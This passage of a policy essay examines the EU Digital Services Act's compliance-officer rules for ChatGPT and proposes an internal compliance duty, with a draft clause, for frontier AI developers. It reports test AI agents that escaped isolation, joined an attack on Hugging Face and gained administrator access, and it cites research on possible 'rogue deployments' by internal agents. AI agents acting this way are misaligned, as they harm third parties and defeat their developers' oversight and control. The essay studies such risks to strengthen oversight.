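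This reading has decent support. The user figures that triggered the designation count only search, and the Commission has treated parts of an app separately before. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. The Commission also designated WhatsApp on the basis of its Channels feature.

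In its announcement, the Commission designates "ChatGPT", not ChatGPT search, and says it can investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system". Article 34 also covers risks from a service's related systems, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could qualify as one.

The wider reading is probably better. Messages between friends on Snapchat are fairly easy to separate from its public videos, but a single ChatGPT conversation can move in and out of web search without the user noticing. A compliance officer who monitored only the answers that used search would have to divide each conversation answer by answer, and would miss how earlier messages shaped a later answer.

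The wider reading is less certain for harms that have little to do with information, such as emotional dependency after months of conversation without a single search. A court could hold that a search designation doesn't cover them, although Article 34 lists physical and mental well-being and the Commission has already used the DSA against addictive design at Meta. The Commission had not published the full decision by early September, when The Next Web called the scope of OpenAI's duties for the conversational part "guesswork". Until the scope is clear, the head of compliance should insist that the first risk assessment cover chat. This would take some staff time and may prove unnecessary, but wrongly omitting chat could leave the assessment incomplete and lead to a fine.

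### Training, in-house models and loss of control

Article 34 covers only risks that come from the service, so it doesn't give compliance officers a general right to supervise an AI company. The table shows how that limit applies to different parts of OpenAI's work.

| Activity | Within the function's reach? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that use web search | Yes | Part of the designated service |
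| Chat without search | Probably | Arguably a related system |
| Training that changes how ChatGPT answers | Probably | Part of the service's design |
| Training a model that OpenAI hasn't released | Mostly not | EU users don't yet receive it |
| In-house model that filters or ranks ChatGPT's answers | Arguable | Could be a related system |
| In-house model used only for research | No, on a plain reading | Not part of the service |
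| ChatGPT harming a third party while it carries out an EU user's task | Arguable | Stems from use of the service |

Training is the most important borderline case. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 lets regulators examine how a general-purpose model is designed, "from training data to output ranking", because design choices affect the information users see. On that view, a compliance officer could ask why a retrained model agrees with users more often, and whether anyone tested the effect on people with delusions. The officer would have much weaker grounds to question OpenAI's decision to train a larger model.

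It is also unclear when the duty to assess a new model begins. Article 34 requires an assessment before the provider deploys "functionalities" likely to have a critical impact, and OpenAI could argue that a new model behind the same chat window isn't a new functionality. That would be a poor reading, since replacing the model can change every answer. But if the officers first see the model a week before release, OpenAI will have made the expensive decisions months earlier. The charter could require OpenAI to tell them when it selects a model for ChatGPT. This would give them time to assess it without making them supervise all research.

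The compliance function would mostly not cover models that OpenAI keeps inside the company. An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 shows how large this gap is. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during tests found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

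An independent officer with the right to see that advice and take an objection to the board might have been very useful. Article 41 wouldn't have provided one, even if it had already applied, because the agents were not part of the service that OpenAI offered in Europe. The attack arguably affected public security, which Article 34 lists, but the article covers only risks that come from the designated service, its related systems or its use. If the agents had used the credentials they found to enter the systems that run ChatGPT, the compliance function would have had a risk to the service itself to investigate.

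Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot reliably stop it, falls mainly under the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties on systemic risk under that law since August 2025. According to The Next Web, an expert group singled out loss of control along with nuclear and biological weapons, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. The AI Act and Article 34 of the Digital Services Act use the term "systemic risk" for different sets of dangers, so a risk file written for one law will not satisfy the other.

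Some of the risks that the Safety Advisory Group reviews also fall under Article 34. If a user in Lyon asks ChatGPT for help with a biological weapon, the danger comes from the use of the designated service and concerns public security, so Article 34 covers it. The compliance function could rely on tests that the group has already reviewed instead of commissioning its own, but it would need to check that they cover the version of ChatGPT that Europeans use.

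The AI Act and the DSA might both fail to cover emotional dependency. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now says the guidance under the AI Act is "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights", and a narrow reading of the designation would exclude the problem from the DSA's strict duties as well. OpenAI's head of compliance will probably have to take a position on this before any regulator or court does.

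### AI features at companies that already have a function

Google, Meta, Microsoft and X develop AI, either themselves or through affiliates, and have had compliance functions for their designated services since 2023. No public document seems to describe one of these functions reviewing a particular AI feature, objecting to it or changing it.

Google comes closest, because it discusses the safeguards for AI Overviews in its 2025 risk report. Its compliance officers must therefore have considered the feature, at least in general terms, when they checked the risk assessment. But Google doesn't say in the report what they asked or whether anything changed.

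The Commission has been investigating Grok since 26 January 2026, but nothing public shows whether X's compliance officers reviewed Grok's image features or challenged how X's risk assessment described them. Nothing public shows whether the compliance functions at Meta and Microsoft have reviewed AI features either.

All these functions cover designated services, not the models behind them. Google Ireland's compliance officers are responsible for a Google model when it writes summaries in Search, but the separate Gemini app isn't among the company's five designated services. That could change, since the Commission's spokesman said in April that it would assess language models case by case, according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026). Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants that search the web to study the ChatGPT decision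 closely.

Outside researchers may find problems before the compliance functions disclose any. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, which could harm media pluralism. From January, researchers can seek similar data about ChatGPT. OpenAI's compliance officers could investigate this first by measuring how often ChatGPT's answers about current events cite news publishers and how many users follow the links.

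## Writing a similar duty for AI developers

To require every leading AI company to have an officer able to challenge the handling of something like the Hugging Face attack, a legislator could start from Article 41 but would have to rewrite much of it. Even the threshold wouldn't work, because the DSA's is based on user numbers and a model still in testing has no users. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, uses computing power and revenue instead. Its main duties, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company can come under the law months before it releases the model.

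That timing matters because some of the danger comes before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before launch couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

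A single failure at an AI developer could also do far more harm than one at a platform. DSA enforcement relies on repeated audits, in which an auditor finds a fault one year and checks for it again the next. SB 53 is about single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A rule for such risks can't rely mainly on a yearly audit, so it needs someone inside the company who hears about a problem the same day.

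### What AI rules already require inside the company

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to Article 41. Developers can show that they meet the AI Act by following the code or in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under Commitment 8, developers of the riskiest models define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the company, give those people appropriate resources and promote "a healthy risk culture" (reproduced in Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025).

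Measure 8.1 of the code follows the three lines model fairly closely. It separates owning a risk from monitoring it and from giving the board assurance about it. A company can satisfy the monitoring part by assigning it to an executive who does not also run research or product development. But the code doesn't require the board to approve that executive's removal.

SB 53 leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that it implements the rest. The developer chooses those practices and must then comply with its own framework. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that nobody systematically checks whether developers comply, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions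 of California's attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to do so. Neither law appears to require an internal function with the protections of Article 41, and no published proposal for AI companies seems to be modeled on that article.

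### Independence when few people understand the risk

Platforms have shown that a large technology company can separate its compliance staff from its product teams and that an auditor can confirm this from an organisation chart, but not that the separation changes what the company launches.

A further problem for AI developers is that the people best able to judge a model's dangers are often the people building it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating research was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's own tests were no longer informative because they had become too easy for the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff.

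A compliance officer trained in law could ask how Anthropic chose the 16 and whether any of them had a stake in the answer, questions that researchers might not think to raise. Judging whether the answers were right takes someone who has trained models, so the function would need both lawyers and researchers.

One solution is to let researchers join the function for a fixed term, perhaps two years, and bar them from assessing any model they helped to build. But a researcher who expects to return to a team soon has a reason to be lenient with it. The head of the function should therefore decide these researchers' appraisals and bonuses while they serve, and the rule should protect them from retaliation after they return.

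The compliance head's pay needs a stricter rule than Article 41 has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that outside evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. A drafter could apply the same rule to the compliance head, because one successful launch at a fast-growing AI company could raise the value of an executive's shares by more than several years' salary.

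### A reporting line to the board that decides

Under the DSA, the compliance function reports no higher than the provider's board, which is often in Dublin. That board can't stop a parent company in San Francisco from training a model or using it internally, so a rule for AI developers has to cover the parent. The Digital Markets Act, which addresses the whole corporate group, offers a precedent.

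"The parent's board" is still too vague for some AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, belongs to the nonprofit above the business. The rule could require each developer to name the body that can halt training, internal use and release, and to give the head direct access to it. If no single body can halt all three, the company would have to create one that can or give the head access to each body that can halt any of them.

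Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that began a six-week outside assessment of OpenAI in early December, already has such a line. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted report. A permanent head of compliance should have at least as much access as a temporary outside evaluator.

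The text should also say that reporting to the chief executive alone is not enough, since X's first auditor accepted that arrangement.

If the reporting line moves up to the parent, its directors may be harder to persuade, because they have more money at stake in a launch than the directors of an Irish subsidiary. The head of compliance should therefore also have an express right to warn the regulator. Article 41 requires compliance officers to cooperate with regulators but gives them no clear right to approach one uninvited.

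### Protection from removal and from smaller punishments

The removal rule is the easiest part of Article 41 to copy. It requires nothing of a company until the company wants to remove its head of compliance, and the company can easily prove that it followed the rule. It is unknown whether the rule has ever kept a head of compliance in the job, since no vote on a removal seems to have become public.

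It also doesn't protect against a smaller bonus or a shrinking team. A drafter can add the GDPR's ban on penalising a data protection officer for doing the job, and extend it to the whole compliance function. SB 53 provides part of this by protecting employees who work on the most severe risks when they report a serious danger. But most of a compliance function's objections concern less serious problems, such as a badly designed test, and employees who put those objections in writing need protection too.

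Surveys of data protection officers suggest that companies ignore them much more often than they punish them, so the drafter should spend at least as much effort on requiring companies to answer compliance officers' objections as on protecting the officers from punishment. The board should also appoint the head of compliance, because an executive who makes the appointment can choose someone unlikely to object and so has less need to remove that person later.

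### Tasks that start before release

The TikTok Lite case showed that regulators can quickly enforce the DSA's duty to assess risky features before launch. For an AI developer, the same duty has to start earlier, before a model is used extensively inside the company. SB 53 already treats such use as a separate decision. The developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The developer must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

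A compliance function would need notice before a major training run begins, before employees or AI agents start using the model widely, and before the company releases it to the public. The first notice may contain little beyond the size of the run and the planned safeguards, since nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It still gives the function time to find out who will test the model and what result would make the company stop.

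A new rule can avoid Article 41's ambiguous word "ensuring" by requiring the compliance function to test the company's conclusions and pursue each objection until someone resolves it.

For example, Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 that covered, among other things, the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Such a threshold makes compliance easier to check. A platform's compliance officer must argue about whether measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", while an AI company's officer can ask whether a model has passed a threshold that the company set in advance. The answer may still be uncertain,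 as it was here, and companies can choose a convenient threshold or change it later.

### Should the head be able to stop a launch?

Article 41 doesn't give the head of compliance the power to stop anything, so experience with platforms can't show whether such a power would help. The argument for it at an AI developer is that an objection raised at the next board meeting may come too late to prevent harm. TikTok could withdraw its rewards programme a few weeks after launch, but a company can't undo a cyberattack that its AI agents have already carried out. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has this power, so a leading developer can evidently operate with it in place.

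There are good arguments against giving the power to an officer. It could weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility, because researchers and directors may assume that anything compliance hasn't stopped must be safe. It would also make the head of compliance a decision-maker whose decisions no second line reviews, and give companies a stronger reason to choose someone unlikely to oppose them. And the head will sometimes be wrong. Halting a large training run leaves very expensive computers idle, delaying a release may keep a less safe model in use, and a rival that never pauses may take the lead.

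These arguments are strong against a permanent veto but much weaker against a short suspension. Suppose the head of compliance can halt an activity for ten days, and the board can end the suspension sooner by a recorded vote. The head then never makes the final decision, but management has to persuade the directors to go ahead, whereas under Article 41 the head has to persuade them to stop. If a company releases five models a year and the head suspends all five, the delays total at most 50 days, and a board that disagrees can cut each one to a few hours.

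The power to suspend training is the most doubtful part, because a model that only processes text on isolated machines can do little harm before anyone uses it. But developers also train and test models as agents that operate computers, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack escaped from a test. Under Commitment 4 of the EU code, developers decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release and use based on whether its risks are acceptable. Being able to suspend training would let the head make them take that decision properly. The power should not cover urgent security repairs, because a ten-day delay could itself cause harm.

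A head may also be too afraid to use the power, particularly the first time. This is a reason to make suspensions short and routine, because a head who can pause a launch for three days to read the test results is more likely to do it than one who has to declare an emergency.

### What the board must do, and how often

Platform boards now hold the meetings that Article 41 requires and keep minutes. But companies could largely define what those meetings had to achieve, so a new rule should name the decisions boards must make. The most important is what level of risk would make the company stop. A board that sets this level before a training run can't easily adjust it to fit the finished model.

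A yearly review is also too slow. *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland to a committee of the British Parliament, summarises METR's finding that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. At that rate, models improve about as much between a board's yearly strategy reviews as they previously did in two years. Reviews every three months would match the schedule of SB 53's internal-use reports. The board should also meet whenever a model crosses a warning threshold.

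Article 41 requires "adequate resources", and a similar duty for AI developers needs to add figures, which should vary by company. The developer could report to the regulator how many people and how much computing power the compliance function requested and received. Computing power should be included because testing a frontier model takes a great deal of it, and a well-staffed function without any would have to rely on the research team's results.

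### Outside audit and the evaluators of 2026

In the platform audits, companies chose and paid their auditors and supplied many of the definitions, and nearly all the companies passed the audit of Article 41. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) had warned of something like this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, before the first reports came out. They feared that the working habits of traditional audit firms would erode parts of the DSA, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines would crowd out ambitious methods. Illinois could face the same problems in 2028.

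Fewer outsiders would also be able to check an AI auditor's work. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) point out that the DSA lets approved researchers request data from platforms, while the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no comparable access. They also distinguish auditors under contract with the company, who may cater to its interests, from those with no contract.

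Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposes adding an audit team inside the company. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests how AI companies could adopt the three lines model to close gaps in who handles which risk. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for the third line, the audit team, which is independent of senior management and reports to the board. The team could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that its quality depends on its people. An internal audit team could also trace compliance requests every month, which neither of X's outside auditors reported doing.

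AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, which platforms haven't tried. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised this in September 2026, and Anthropic gave a team from METR such access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its arrangements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's announcement at length.

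| Arrangement | Size or length | What the evaluators can examine | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Redactions within agreed categories; Anthropic decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Redactions of confidential material; use of what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
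| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Approval of Transluce's staff; redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms improve on its recent practice. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said that the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications. It can now ask for redactions, but under Apollo's terms it cannot do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

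The terms still give assessors much less access than employees have, as Transluce itself says. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

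These limits are the most damaging for anyone who wants to know whether a company listens to its safety staff, because an ignored request leaves traces in messages and in the sender's memory. The assessments announced at OpenAI don't seem to cover that question anyway, since they concern the behaviour of models and the systems that monitor them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic describes a broader arrangement, in which embedded evaluators can follow how the company makes decisions, speak directly to employees and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

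METR's first report from inside Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of this. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely. But according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Given the blank spaces in X's public audit reports, a duty to describe what is missing would be worth including in any audit rule.

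The parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White refused on 4 December, while accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A rule for AI developers should guarantee the regulator the full report, as the DSA does for the Commission.

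The more basic objection is that these arrangements last only as long as the company wants them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to the company, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. This is a fair criticism of relying on METR alone, but METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is more than most platform auditors have done on Article 41.

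Funding raises the same problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only Transluce's computing costs, equipment and workspace. A levy on developers, with the regulator choosing the auditor, would separate the auditor's funding from the developer it audits more reliably than either arrangement.

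Embedded evaluators can't replace a compliance function, because they leave after a few weeks or months and nobody in the company has to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A compliance head has a permanent place in the company but, unlike the evaluators, no right to publish. The evaluators could therefore check whether the company listens to the head, and the head could follow up the evaluators' findings after they leave.

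### A draft clause

The clause below combines the parts of Article 41 that seem worth keeping with the changes suggested above. It assumes that a separate definition sets the thresholds for "major" and "extensive", and that the country has a regulator able to read the result.

> 1. A frontier AI developer shall have a risk compliance function that is independent of research, product and sales.
> 2. Its head shall report directly to the board that controls training and release. Only that board may appoint, pay or remove the head. Nobody may penalise the function's staff for doing their work.
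> 3. The function shall have direct access to models, logs, test results and employees.
> 4. The developer shall inform the head before a major training run, extensive internal use or a release, and immediately after a serious incident.
> 5. The head may suspend the activity concerned for up to ten days. Only the board may lift a suspension early, by a recorded vote with reasons.
> 6. The developer shall answer every written objection within five working days and record what changed.
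> 7. Each year the regulator shall appoint an auditor, who shall trace a sample of objections to their outcome, send the regulator an unredacted report and publish a summary.

### Could a company satisfy it and still ignore the function?

If OpenAI had treated the suspicious activity in June 2026 as a serious incident, under this clause the head would have heard about it once staff had linked it to the test, and could have suspended the test that day. Whether this would have prevented any harm depends on how far the agents had already got. If the company had decided that the incident wasn't serious, the head would have needed to find it in the logs, which is why paragraph 3 lets the head read them without anyone's permission.

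A company that wanted to comply only on paper would probably start by having its board appoint a head who never objects. The auditor would then have no objections to trace and nothing to criticise. This is a fault in paragraph 7, and the remedy is to have the auditor sample decisions instead of objections, including some on which the head stayed silent. The auditor could then ask what the head knew about each model and why they did not object.

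Another company might appoint a good head of compliance and wear that person down by ignoring all the function's objections, while still complying with every paragraph of the duty. Suppose the function sends 40 objections in a year. The research teams answer each one within five working days, politely and with reasons, but change nothing. The head suspends two releases, and each time the directors vote by email within an hour to go ahead.

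Under Article 41 this company would very likely receive a positive audit conclusion. Under the draft, the auditor would report in its published summary that none of the sampled objections had changed anything, and the regulator would have the times of both votes. This would embarrass the company but would not put it in breach. The draft could also let the regulator presume that the compliance function is not independent when a year's objections have had no effect. The company would then have to prove otherwise, which it could do from its test results if the objections really were all mistaken. This would be better than requiring the company to accept a fixed share of objections, which would only encourage the function to send objections that are easy to accept.

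Even then, the research teams could accept 20 small objections, about the wording of a warning or the date of a test, and reject the one that concerned a dangerous model. The auditor would see that most objections had led to changes. To notice the problem, the auditor would have to know which of the 21 objections mattered, which takes the same scarce expertise that the company needed.
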